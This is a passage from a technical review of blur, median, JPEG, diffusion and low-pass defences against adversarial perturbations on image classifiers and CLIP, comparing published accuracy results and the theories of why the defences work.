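The loss to the photograph is still considerable. For a 224×224 image whose power falls exactly as 1/f², the 5×5 Gaussian has these effects, leaving aside the average brightness, which it doesn't change:

| Passes | Energy the photograph keeps | Energy independent signs keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 19% |
| 7 | 60% | 2.6% |

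One pass doubles the ratio of the photograph's standard deviation to the perturbation's, and seven passes raise it nearly fivefold. The estimate depends on the exponent. After seven passes, the photograph keeps about half its energy with Ruderman's value for woods and about three quarters with the value for beaches.

Photographs also depart from the power law at the finest scales, which matter most for a smoothing filter. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) measured fifteen patches of a landscape photograph and found an exponent of 2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies. At high frequencies, the shape of the spectrum depended on the camera's calibration, lens blur or later processing, not on what the patch showed. Lens blur reduces the fine detail that a filter could remove, so a photograph from a soft lens loses less than the table suggests. Sensor noise adds fine-scale variation, so a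 noisy photograph loses more.

Ruderman's data also allow a check without assumptions about the spectrum. He averaged his photographs over blocks of N×N pixels and measured how the standard deviation of the averages shrank as the blocks grew. It shrank only as about N^−0.2, whereas it would shrink as 1/N if the pixels were independent. At N = 3, the size of the small mean filter, the photographs therefore keep 80% of their standard deviation, while independent noise keeps 33%. Ruderman made this measurement on the logarithm of brightness, but he found much the same power spectrum using brightness itself.

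### Smoothed clean and attacked images converge

The 40% of energy that seven passes remove from a typical photograph includes sharp edges and fine texture, which further smoothing cannot restore. The share of energy removed does not measure how much recognisable content is lost.

Cha and colleagues measured how much smoothing damages an image. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with PGD at 16/255, then repeatedly smoothed both the clean and attacked versions. After each pass, they calculated the mean squared difference between each smoothed version and the original, unsmoothed photograph. With more passes, the errors for the two versions became almost identical, but both kept rising.

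Linearity explains the shape of the curves. After i passes, the error of the attacked image is

x − Gⁱ(x′) = [x − Gⁱ(x)] − Gⁱ(δ)

The bracket is the detail that smoothing has removed from the photograph, and it grows with every pass. The last term is what remains of the perturbation, and it shrinks. Cha and colleagues plot the curves without giving values in the text, but an example shows the likely proportions. Assume independent signs, a 1/f² photograph with a standard deviation of one fifth of the pixel range, and no correlation between the removed detail and the remaining perturbation. The mean squared differences, in thousandths on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, are then:

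| Passes | Smoothed clean image to original | Smoothed attacked image to original | Between the two smoothed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 0.1 |

After seven smoothing passes, the attacked image in this example is almost three times as far from the original photograph as it was before smoothing. Blurring moves the clean and attacked versions to nearly the same blurred picture rather than restoring the original, so the label is correct only if the classifier can still recognise that picture. With a wider 11×11 kernel, Cha and colleagues found accuracy of only 21% on clean images and 20% on attacked ones.

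A designer can gain only so much by adjusting the strength of the blur, because a stronger blur makes the classifier more likely to give the original and attacked images the same label but less likely to label them correctly. Cha and colleagues therefore pair the blur with a small network, trained only on unattacked photographs, that is meant to restore the lost detail.

### Median filters and JPEG compression

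Defenders also use median filters and JPEG compression, which many papers group with blurring. The equation at the start of this argument does not hold for them because they are not linear.

*Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters* (Dang and Matsui, 2020) describes the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its window. Applying a three-pixel median to the four-pixel row, with its ends joined, shows how this filter differs from the blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼.

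| Row | Pixel values | After the linear filter | After the median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8, 8, 4, 4 | 7, 7, 5, 5 | 8, 8, 4, 4 |
| Attacked | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 7, 7, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 5, 5 |

The linear filter blurs the edge but makes the two rows identical. The median filter preserves the edge perfectly in the original row, but the attacked row still differs from it by −1, −1, +1, +1. This perturbation is as large as before but varies more slowly. A linear filter can't do this because it never moves energy from one frequency to another.

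Median filters are generally poor at shrinking sign perturbations. If five pixels in a flat nine-pixel patch change by +ε and four by −ε, a mean filter leaves a change of ε/9, but a median filter leaves the full ε. If a median filter still corrects the label, it may do so by rearranging the perturbation rather than by cancelling positive and negative changes.

The median filter's advantage is that it damages the clean image less. Dang and Matsui tested both filters on a few of their own pictures, using the Inception v3 network. On an unattacked photograph of a vending machine, the Gaussian filter lowered the network's confidence in the correct label more than the median did. This result fits the four-pixel row, though one photograph is very little evidence.

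The discrete cosine transform in JPEG compression is linear, but rounding each coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step size is not. Suppose the step size is 24 and the perturbation adds 4 to a coefficient. If the photograph's coefficient was 0, the sum rounds back to 0 and the change disappears. If it was 10, the original rounds to 0 but the perturbed value of 14 rounds to 24, so compression increases the change from 4 to 24. JPEG's effect on a perturbation therefore depends on the photograph, whereas a Gaussian blur changes the perturbation the same way in every photograph.

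Rounding also works as a threshold. Many of a photograph's high-frequency coefficients are close to zero, and rounding erases any change to these smaller than half a step. At quality 90, the setting Cha and colleagues tested, the standard steps for brightness run from 2 to 24 levels. A perturbation that shifts each pixel of a grey-scale image by ε, with independent signs, changes each coefficient by about ε on average. At 1/255, the budget in the agama example, this is far below half of the coarser steps, and compression removes nearly all of the change to coefficients near zero. At 16/255, close to half of the changes exceed the threshold even where the step is 24, and more do where it is finer. A blur removes the same fraction of a perturbation at any budget, but JPEG at a fixed quality removes a smaller fraction of larger perturbations. This fits the finding by Cha and colleagues that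 JPEG gave almost no protection against PGD at 16/255.

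## How much accuracy smoothing restores

Weakening a perturbation restores the correct label only if the classifier can still recognise the blurred photograph, so a filter must be judged by accuracy on both attacked and unattacked images. Working with the VGG-16 and AlexNet networks, Li and Li made 4,000 attacked ImageNet images using L-BFGS, an optimiser that looks for a small change producing a chosen wrong label. The attack set no fixed limit on the size of the change, and it usually raised confidence in the wrong label above 90%. On the attacked images that their detector had flagged, a 3×3 mean filter raised top-5 accuracy from almost 0 to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% for the original photographs. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the five that score highest.

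A 5×5 mean filter reached only 68.0%, although it removes more of a perturbation with independent signs than the 3×3 filter does, probably because it also does more damage to the photographs. Li and Li don't report how much accuracy is lost when either filter is applied to unattacked images. That loss would matter less in their design, because they filter only the images that their detector flags. The detector's accuracy was about 91% with VGG-16 and 83% with AlexNet. An older method that crops the photograph around the object reached 82.6%, more than either filter.

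### Seven Gaussian passes on ResNet-152

Dziugaite and colleagues tested JPEG compression on adversarial images in 2016. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed total-variation minimisation, which rebuilds an image with less variation between neighbouring pixels. The same year, Weilin Xu and colleagues proposed feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the image, and treats an image as attacked if this changes the network's answer too much. Thang and Matsui built a similar detector from Gaussian and median filters in *Automated Detection System for Adversarial Examples with High-Frequency Noises Sieve* (2019). They report detection rates of 99.7% to 100% in many settings on MNIST and ImageNet. Detection is easier than recovery because the filter only has to change the network's answer, not restore the correct one.

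Cha and colleagues tested several of these filters against the same attacks on ResNet-152, using the ImageNet validation photographs. None of the attacks took the filters into account. The three L∞ attacks used ten steps of 1.6/255 and could change each pixel value by at most 16/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | No attack | L∞ PGD | L∞ with momentum | L∞ with varied inputs | L2 PGD | L2 Carlini-Wagner |
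|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.25 | 6.20 | 6.34 | 0.43 | 10.66 | 9.37 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 78.13 | 6.25 | 6.36 | 0.61 | 29.01 | 26.78 |
| Fewer colour levels | 76.66 | 6.22 | 6.35 | 0.46 | 41.08 | 46.37 |
| Total-variation minimisation | 69.84 | 17.41 | 9.32 | 5.02 | 59.15 | 59.37 |
| 5×5 Gaussian, seven passes | 63.32 | 44.92 | 24.28 | 22.28 | 60.65 | 60.36 |
| Gaussian plus restoration network | 68.93 | 48.06 | 39.05 | 33.29 | 64.28 | 64.32 |

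Under L∞ PGD, the blur restores almost 39 percentage points of accuracy, while JPEG restores practically none. Accuracy on blurred attacked images is still 33 points below the undefended network's accuracy on clean ones. The blur itself accounts for about 15 of those points, since it lowers clean accuracy from 78.25% to 63.32%, and the remaining perturbation accounts for the other 18.

The L2 results look much better, but the perturbations were also much smaller. With the blur, accuracy under L2 PGD is within three points of clean accuracy, so the blur itself causes almost all of the loss. The L2 budget was 5, a root-mean-square change of only 3.3/255 per value on a 224×224 colour photograph. The step length was 0.1, so if this attack also took ten steps, its gradient steps covered at most a fifth of the budget. Even JPEG compression helps against perturbations of this size.

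The blur does only about half as well against the other two L∞ attacks as it does against PGD. The momentum attack adds earlier gradients to the current one. This tends to keep each pixel value changing in the same direction, so more values probably reach the full 16/255 than under PGD. The attack with varied inputs randomly resizes and pads the image before computing a gradient, which favours perturbations that still work after a slight distortion. Cha and colleagues don't test these explanations, but the 44.92% figure clearly doesn't hold for every attack with a budget of 16/255.

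The PGD result holds for other classifiers. The same blur raised accuracy from 6.60% to 45.04% on WideResNet-101, and from 7.81% to 46.43% on ResNeXt-101. Clean accuracy fell by 19 points on the first and 15 on the second.

Cha and colleagues also compared smoothing with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. Their adversarially trained ResNet-152 had a clean accuracy of 63.96%, about the same as the ordinary network with the blur. Against untargeted PGD, the two smoothing methods had up to four times the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network. This comparison favours smoothing, because the attacker knows the adversarially trained classifier but doesn't know about the filter. When the attacker computed the perturbation on a different network, WideResNet-101, the adversarially trained network was the most robust.

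### Too much blur

With Cha and colleagues' 11×11 Gaussian filter instead of the 5×5 one, the classifier fails on about four in five photographs, whether or not the photographs had been attacked. Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018), in *FAdeML*, found a similar limit on photographs of German traffic signs. They used L-BFGS, FGSM and iterative FGSM to make a VGG network confuse signs, for example by reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. Averaging filters undid the attacks when the attacker hadn't accounted for them. The network's top-5 accuracy rose as the filter averaged more neighbouring pixels, up to about 32, then fell as the filter began to erase features that distinguish the signs.

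### A network that restores blurred detail

Cha and colleagues' restoration network, F, works alongside the 11×11 Gaussian filter, G. The combined output for an image x is

N(x) = G(x) + F(x)

F is trained only on clean photographs, by minimising the squared difference between N(x) and x. F therefore learns to predict x − G(x), the detail that the blur G removes. The attacked image goes through N seven times before it reaches the classifier.

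An ordinary denoising network would fail here because, if its input and training target are the same clean photograph x, it can reach zero error by copying. It does this by outputting x − G(x), which gives back x when added to G(x). For an attacked image x′, the same rule gives back x′, including the perturbation. Cha and colleagues confirmed this with DnCNN, a standard denoiser, which reproduced its input almost perfectly, along with the perturbation.

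A blind-spot network avoids copying its input because it has to predict each part of the image from the surrounding pixels, without seeing the part itself. In this version, the hidden part is a block of 2×2 pixels. The surrounding pixels are useful for predicting a photograph, because an edge that enters the block on one side usually leaves it on the other, but they are much less useful for predicting a perturbation whose values are nearly independent beyond a very short distance. The blur does include the hidden pixels, but an 11×11 Gaussian gives the centre pixel only about 6% of the weight, so little of that pixel's own perturbation remains after one pass.

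Tests with parts of the method removed show how much each contributes under L∞ PGD:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 11×11 Gaussian alone | 21.35% | 19.98% |
| 5×5 Gaussian alone | 63.32% | 44.92% |
| Network predicting single pixels | 67.62% | 39.93% |
| Network predicting single pixels, plus 11×11 Gaussian | 66.51% | 21.37% |
| Network predicting 2×2 blocks | 65.08% | 46.07% |
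| Network predicting 2×2 blocks, plus 11×11 Gaussian | 69.07% | 48.06% |

Predicting blocks instead of single pixels greatly improves robust accuracy. If adjacent perturbation values are correlated, a network that sees all of a pixel's neighbours can partly reconstruct the perturbation at that pixel, and hiding a block makes this harder. That may explain some of the improvement, but it does not explain why adding the Gaussian halves the robust accuracy of the single-pixel version.

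The 5×5 blur lowers clean accuracy by 15 points, and the full method consistently recovers between five and six of them. The method's advantage over the blur under PGD, about three points, is less certain, because robust accuracy varied from 46.49% to 49.14% with no consistent trend when Cha and colleagues trained the network on different numbers of photographs. The advantage is much larger under the momentum attack, where accuracy rises from 24.28% to 39.05%.

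### Commercial services and the Square attack

Cha and colleagues also tested four commercial image-labelling services whose classifiers they could not inspect. They computed targeted L∞ PGD perturbations at 16/255 on a group of five public networks and submitted the attacked photographs to each service. They kept a photograph only if the attack replaced all five of its top labels, and collected 100 test pairs of clean and attacked images per service. The score is the share of the five original labels that the service returns after filtering. Without a filter, it is therefore 100% for clean images and 0% for attacked ones.

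| Service | JPEG: clean / attacked | 5×5 Gaussian: clean / attacked | Gaussian plus network: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78% / 12% | 68% / 26% | 74% / 28% |
| Microsoft Azure | 82% / 8% | 63% / 23% | 80% / 21% |
| Google | 75% / 10% | 55% / 21% | 72% / 27% |
| Clarifai | 78% / 58% | 79% / 65% | 86% / 62% |

On three of the services, blurring restored only about a quarter of the labels, though this was at least twice as many as JPEG restored. Blurring restored more on Clarifai, but JPEG did nearly as well there, so that result is weak evidence that smoothing in particular helps. Blurring also had to use far fewer passes than for ResNet-152. On a separate set of 20 pairs per service, one Gaussian pass gave the best average across clean and attacked images on three services, and two passes did on Azure. The restoration network mainly helped with clean photographs.

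The lighter filters restored the most accuracy against the Square attack, which builds its perturbation from blocks without using gradients. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 300 queries per image, the attack lowered ResNet-152's accuracy to 38.00%. Reducing the number of colour levels raised it to 62.57%, JPEG to 58.81%, the restoration method to 58.52% and the Gaussian alone to 55.31%. Against the L2 version of the attack, accuracy reached 63.20% with JPEG and 51.57% with the Gaussian.

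Cha and colleagues attribute the L∞ result to the block structure, but the accuracy the blur loses on clean images explains at least as much of it. The attack lowers accuracy by only eight points with the blur, from 63.32% to 55.31%, and by 19 points with JPEG, from 78.13% to 58.81%. JPEG is still more accurate under attack because its clean accuracy is much higher.

### Low-pass filtering for CLIP

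More recent work tries to use the low-pass image without paying its full cost. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, defend CLIP, a model that converts images and text into vectors called embeddings. To label a photograph, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Their method has two stages:

1. Apply a Gaussian low-pass filter and compare the embeddings of the original and filtered images. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, classify the original image without changing it.
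2. Otherwise, compute a small correction to the image, of at most 4/255 per pixel value. Three gradient steps move the image's embedding towards that of the filtered copy and away from that of the image as it arrived. The classifier then receives the corrected image, which keeps its fine detail.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation of only 1/255 from ten steps of PGD, the results for the B/16 version of CLIP were:

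| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 0.0% |
| Low-pass filter alone | 58.1% | 30.5% |
| Contrastive Spectral Rectification | 62.5% | 58.9% |

The loss on clean images is small because the first stage leaves most of them untouched. On attacked images, most of the improvement over plain low-pass filtering comes from the second stage's push away from the attacked embedding. When Nie and colleagues tried that stage with only the pull towards the filtered copy, robust accuracy averaged 51.6% over six general datasets, including ImageNet, compared with 50.0% for the plain filter. Adding the push raised the average to 69.8%.

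That push probably does more than remove the perturbation. An untargeted attacker uses the correct label to choose which way to move the image, so moving it the opposite way can lead towards the correct label even if CLIP would have misclassified the clean photograph. On a dataset of aircraft types, the defended model classified 31.2% of attacked images correctly, but only 22.7% of clean ones. Nie and colleagues saw the same reversal under stronger attacks and also attribute it to information about the decision boundary contained in the attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy was 60.3% against a PGD attack that pushes the image away from its correct description, 46.9% against targeted PGD, and 49.7% against an attack that uses no labels. The two lower figures are better estimates of what the method recovers without help from the correct label.

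The plain filter also works better on some versions of CLIP than on others. Over the six general datasets at 1/255, it gave a robust accuracy of 38.0% on B/32 and 66.9% on the larger L/14, where it did not reduce clean accuracy. On B/16, average robust accuracy fell from 50.0% to 37.4% when the budget rose to 4/255 and PGD took 50 steps.

The method depends on the filtered copy being closer to the truth than the original. Nie and colleagues tested their defence against an attack that alters the colours of the whole photograph, and accuracy was only 3.7%. A low-pass filter doesn't remove such a change, so the filtered copy is misleading too.

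### Diffusion models that keep the low frequencies

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove random noise step by step. Used as a purifier, it first adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise to produce a clean-looking photograph. Choosing the amount of noise involves the same compromise as choosing the strength of a blur. With DiffPure, a 2022 purifier, accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rose from 40.63% at the lowest noise setting to 48.24% at the middle one, then fell to 41.67% at the highest. Clean accuracy fell from 73.96% to 61.71% over the same range.

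Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, argue that the noise added during purification needlessly damages low frequencies, which the attack has changed least. At each denoising step, their method splits the model's current estimate of the clean image into Fourier waves. For the lowest-frequency waves, it copies the amplitude from the attacked image and keeps the phase within a fixed distance of the attacked image's. The diffusion model supplies everything else. A blur also keeps the attacked image's low frequencies, but it weakens the high ones, whereas this method fills them in with plausible detail.

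On the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10, the best setting copied the strengths of only 25 of the 1,024 frequency components in each colour channel. Keeping the low frequencies still raised robust accuracy from 71.68% to 77.35%, with almost no change in accuracy on clean images.

On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and L∞ PGD at 4/255, Pei and colleagues report 71.88% clean and 59.77% robust accuracy. The attacker took the purifier into account, so these scores are not comparable with those for Gaussian smoothing. LoRID, the closest of the other purifiers they list, had 73.98% clean and 56.54% robust accuracy. The test used a sample of 512 photographs, so the difference in robust accuracy is about 17 images.

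## Small size and fragility under any distortion

A blur can restore the correct label while leaving much of the perturbation in the image. How much of the perturbation a filter must remove depends on why such small changes fool a classifier and on how much larger the attacker makes the perturbation than the smallest one that works.

### Why a tiny change is enough

The linear model introduced earlier has d input values and weights of equal magnitude m. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a perturbation that changes each input value by ε shifts the score by εmd if its signs match those of the weights. If its signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is only εm√d.

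An aligned perturbation moves the score √d times as far as random signs of the same size, where d is the number of values in the image. A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so the ratio is about 388. To match an aligned change of 1/255, random signs would need a size of 388/255, more than the whole pixel range. If the weights follow a bell curve instead of sharing one magnitude, the ratio falls to about 310.

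Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attack, even in training. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack networks trained on MNIST digits, changing each pixel by up to ε, a quarter of the pixel range. An ordinary network mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked images. Training on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel lowered this only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM images lowered it to 17.9%.

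A classifier with many inputs is not necessarily vulnerable. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a small perturbation can change a linear classifier's label if the image's score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. Suppose a classifier separates bright photographs from dark ones by their average brightness. If a photograph's average is 0.1 above the threshold, an attacker must lower the pixel values by 0.1 on average to change the label, whatever the resolution. This condition explains why some linear classifiers resist attack, which *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) counts as evidence against the linear explanation.

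*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the √d rule to nonlinear networks. The decision boundary is the surface in image space where the classifier's label changes, and the shortest route to it from a photograph meets it at a right angle. A random direction in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along that route, so random noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest route to reach the boundary. The rule holds even when the network's score is highly nonlinear, as long as the boundary is nearly flat.

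An attack confined to m randomly chosen dimensions of the input's d should need a perturbation √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attack. In tests on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, the average ratio over 1,000 images was within 4% of this prediction for every m from d/4 down to d/100. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long.

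*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the assumption that the network is close to linear. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, and the paper's method finds every bend along a straight line through the space of images. The original photograph and its FGSM copy lay on different pieces, with more bends between them than along a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result rules out a single linear piece, but the number of bends doesn't show how sharply the score turns at each one. Small changes can still add up if the score keeps moving the same way overall, and the argument from a nearly flat boundary doesn't require a linear score.

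Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under attack and errors under random noise are the same phenomenon. To see how they could be, suppose the decision boundary is flat. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error 1% of the time, the boundary is about 2.3σ from the image. The noise is about 388σ long on a 224×224 colour photograph, so an attacker who knows the shortest route to the boundary needs a perturbation only 1/167 as long.

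### Attacks that stop at the boundary

An attack that minimizes the change needed to alter the label stops just past the decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack does this at its default setting, so a filter has to undo only a small part of the shift to restore the original label. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed and can use the whole perturbation budget.

In the linear model, suppose an aligned perturbation of size D just reaches the boundary, and the attacker uses one of size kD. If the filter leaves a fraction a of the shift in the score, the correct label returns when

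a · k < 1

By the earlier estimate for independent weights, one pass of the 5×5 Gaussian leaves 36% of the shift and seven passes leave about 5%. One pass would then undo attacks up to 2.8 times the minimum size, and seven passes up to about 20 times. These figures ignore the blur's effect on the photograph's own score, so the real limits are probably lower.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes attacks that move an image a tiny distance to the decision boundary and about the same distance beyond it. The total shift is about twice the distance to the boundary (k ≈ 2), so the filter has to remove just over half of it to bring the image back across.

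A defence can also reduce the shift without shrinking the perturbation. If a distortion reversed the signs of a randomly chosen quarter of the perturbation's values, their contribution would cancel that of another quarter, and the shift would fall by half. The perturbation's L2 and L∞ norms would not change.

### Five distortions with similar results

If an attacked image is only just past the boundary, perhaps almost any change would move it back. This is the rival explanation for why blurring works, and the main evidence for it comes from Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*. They attacked ImageNet photographs with the L2 Carlini-Wagner method, tuned to keep the perturbation as small as possible, which reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to zero. The attack took no account of any defence. They then applied five kinds of distortion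 at various strengths:

- frequency compression, which removes the highest Fourier frequencies
- colour-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels
- low-rank compression, which rebuilds the image from its largest singular values
- uniform random noise
- Gaussian random noise

At its best strength, each distortion restored accuracy to about 70%, compared with 76.13% on clean photographs. Accuracy also peaked at similar L2 distances between the image before and after distortion. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that a distortion's size matters more than its type. Frequency compression, which is a low-pass filter, had no clear advantage over noise.

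Distortions of widely different sizes can recover the correct label. For one ImageNet photograph, six distortions did so, with L2 sizes from 1.8 for low-rank compression to 6.7 for uniform noise. The larger figure corresponds to a typical change of about 4.4/255 per pixel value.

The range of noise levels that restores the correct label depends on the strength of the attack. Dziedzic and Krishnan took an attacked ImageNet photograph, added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise, and recorded 100 predictions at each level. The label changed from the attacker's to the correct one, then to unrelated ones as the noise overwhelmed the picture. When they strengthened the attack, that range shrank and finally disappeared, although the perturbation remained imperceptible.

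The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting that makes the wrong label lead by a chosen margin. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0 to about 10 allowed strong attacks to give the wrong label almost 100% of the probability. The smallest attacks leave images so close to the decision boundary that several very different distortions can move them back across it. Comparing distortions on these attacks alone therefore gives little evidence about which would work best against larger ones.

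### Why noise restores more than half of the labels

This simple explanation doesn't fully account for the effect of random noise. If the boundary is flat and the attacked image is just past it, noise moves the image back about half the time and further away the other half. Noise could therefore restore no more than half of the labels, however small the overshoot. But the 70% accuracy after adding noise is about nine tenths of ResNet-50's accuracy on clean photographs.

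The boundary must therefore curve around many of these images, so that most nearby points have the correct label. Let s be the score of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, and let n be noise with standard deviation σ. To second order, the noise changes s by

n · ∇s + ½ nᵀHn

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of s. The first term averages to zero. The second averages to ½σ² times the trace of H, which is the sum of the curvature over all d directions. If the trace is positive, noise raises the correct label's score on average, even though the noise itself has no preferred direction.

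Tabacof and Valle made 100 noisy copies of each of their 125 attacked ImageNet images and of each original, using noise with the same variance as the perturbation. For almost every image, the copies either all kept the label or all changed it. A flat boundary can't explain the cases where all the copies changed, because it would leave at least half of them on the attacker's side. But the noise had to be considerably stronger than the perturbation before every attacked image lost the attacker's label, so many of these images were not very fragile. The original photographs were even more stable.

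Fawzi and colleagues found evidence that decision boundaries are flat, but the boundaries could still curve enough to matter here. In one setting, their rough estimate from plots satisfied the theory's condition for a random subspace with about a thousandth as many dimensions as the input, or about 150 dimensions on ImageNet. The condition for a single random direction is about 150 times as strict.

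Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, reach the opposite conclusion from Dziedzic and Krishnan. They prove that if a flat boundary lies at distance r from an image, random noise of length up to R crosses it with probability at most

½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

For a 224×224 colour photograph and random noise ten times as long as the shortest route back to the correct class, the probability that the noise moves the image far enough in that direction is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. This suggests that noise alone is very unlikely to restore an attacked image.

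The inference depends on the boundary being flat and on how far past it the attack goes. If the attack stops just past the boundary, r is tiny compared with R and the bound rises towards one half. Their ImageNet results also suggest that the flat model is too simple. For each photograph they had successfully attacked, they drew 2,000 noise samples up to ten times as long as the smallest successful perturbation they had found. At least one sample changed the label for 2.5% of the photographs with ResNet-50 and 1.4% with VGG-19. These shares are small but far larger than the bound allows, so either the boundaries curve or the attacks missed much smaller perturbations that would have worked.

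### Gradients and curvature around attacked images

Dziedzic and Krishnan looked for direct signs of instability, mostly on CIFAR-10. For each image, they computed the gradient of the loss for every possible label, which measures how steeply that loss changes with the pixels. The gradient was smallest for the label the network had chosen in 99% of the original images, but in only 1% of the images attacked by the default Carlini-Wagner method. Adding noise to the attacked images increased the gradient for the wrong label and reduced it for the correct one. When the perturbation was larger, the chosen label more often had the smallest gradient, as in the original images.

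For 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, they also computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the pixels, which measures the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. On average, it was about ten times as large for attacked images as for the originals. They take this as evidence that attacked images are unstable and that random noise can easily change their labels.

The eigenvalue is weak evidence for that explanation, because it can rise even if the boundary is flat. For a classifier with two labels and a linear score, the curvature of the loss is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label, so it is about 25 times as large on the boundary, where p = 0.5, as at p = 0.99. Some of the tenfold increase could therefore come from the network's low confidence near the boundary. The largest eigenvalue also measures curvature in only one direction, while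 the average effect of noise depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions, which they didn't report.

### Evidence from stronger attacks

The fragility explanation fits less well with attacks that go well past the boundary. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) added uniform random noise to clean photographs and to PGD-attacked ones, then measured how far CLIP's embedding moved relative to its length. With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per value, the embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of clean images. Only stronger noise moved them disproportionately far. Xing and colleagues call this resistance to weak noise "false stability" and suggest that maximising the loss traps an image in a region that small random changes can't move it out of.

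The stable embeddings of PGD images are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial images are fragile under any small distortion. They are compatible with the Carlini-Wagner results, however, because PGD is not designed to stop at the decision boundary. A stable embedding also doesn't guarantee a stable label, since an image near a boundary can change label after a very small movement.

Nie and colleagues cite this result when they say that random noise had failed to show the fragility of adversarial images. Low-pass filtering did reveal it in CLIP's embeddings. The two distortions probably differed in size as well as frequency, so this contrast is not clear evidence for an explanation based on frequency. A filter can easily change an image far more than Xing and colleagues' weaker noise did. Uniform noise of up to 4/255 has a standard deviation of only 2.3/255, while a single pass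 of the 5×5 Gaussian changed pixel values by about 15/255 in the earlier example of a typical photograph, more than six times as much. Nie and colleagues used a different filter, so this is only a rough comparison.

The results from Cha and colleagues at 16/255 have the same weakness. Repeated blurring restored much of ResNet-152's accuracy against PGD, while JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction restored almost none. Their colour-depth setting leaves 16 levels spaced 17/255 apart, so rounding changes a typical value by about 5/255. Seven passes of the Gaussian change the example photograph by about 26/255. The blur therefore changed the image more than the attack did, and the rounding changed it less, so an account based only on size would also predict that the blur works better.

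The gap between these defences was much narrower under the L2 attacks, whose perturbations were smaller. This fits the view that almost any distortion can undo a small perturbation, while a larger one requires a distortion that is bigger or better matched to it. The published comparisons don't show whether the size of the distortion or its match to the perturbation matters more at 16/255.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

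An experimenter could separate the effect of a distortion's frequency from the effect of its size by applying distortions of equal size in different frequency bands, and repeating this across a range of sizes. Photographs make this fairly easy because each octave of a typical photograph holds about the same energy, so removing any one octave produces a distortion of about the same L2 size. For a 224×224 photograph with a standard deviation of one fifth of the pixel range, that size is about 19/255 per value.

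The octaves hold very different shares of a perturbation with independent signs. The finest holds three quarters of its energy, the next three sixteenths, and the third about one twentieth. In the linear model with independent weights, removing an octave reduces the shift in the score by the same share. This gives the following predictions if the cure depends on removing the perturbation:

| Distortion | Shift in the score that remains | Largest attack undone, as a multiple of the minimum |
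|---|---|---|
| Remove periods of 2 to 4 pixels | 25% | 4.0 |
| Remove periods of 4 to 8 pixels | 81% | 1.2 |
| Remove periods of 8 to 16 pixels | 95% | 1.05 |
| Add random noise of the same size | 100% on average | about 1 |

If only the size of the distortion matters, all four distortions should restore similar numbers of labels at every budget, and fewer as the budget grows. The experiment should therefore run from the smallest Carlini-Wagner perturbations, where both explanations predict that many distortions work, to PGD at 16/255, where their predictions differ. It should also apply every distortion to clean photographs, because a classifier may depend more on one octave than another.

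There doesn't seem to be a published experiment of this kind, though several come close. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) added noise of controlled size at one frequency at a time to 1,000 correctly classified images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 was most sensitive to low and high frequencies, while one trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, was sensitive to low frequencies but not high ones. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) measured how noise in separate frequency bands affects ImageNet networks. Both studies used unattacked images, so they provide only the control.

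Nie and colleagues varied both the frequency band and the budget, but they restricted the attack, rather than the distortion, to each band. Their results show which frequencies an attacker can best use against CLIP, but not whether removing a band restores more labels than adding the same amount of noise.

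## Which spatial frequencies the perturbations occupy

If blurring restores an image's original label by removing the perturbation, much of the perturbation's energy must be at frequencies that blurring weakens. Several groups have measured the spectra of attacks that could use any frequency, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

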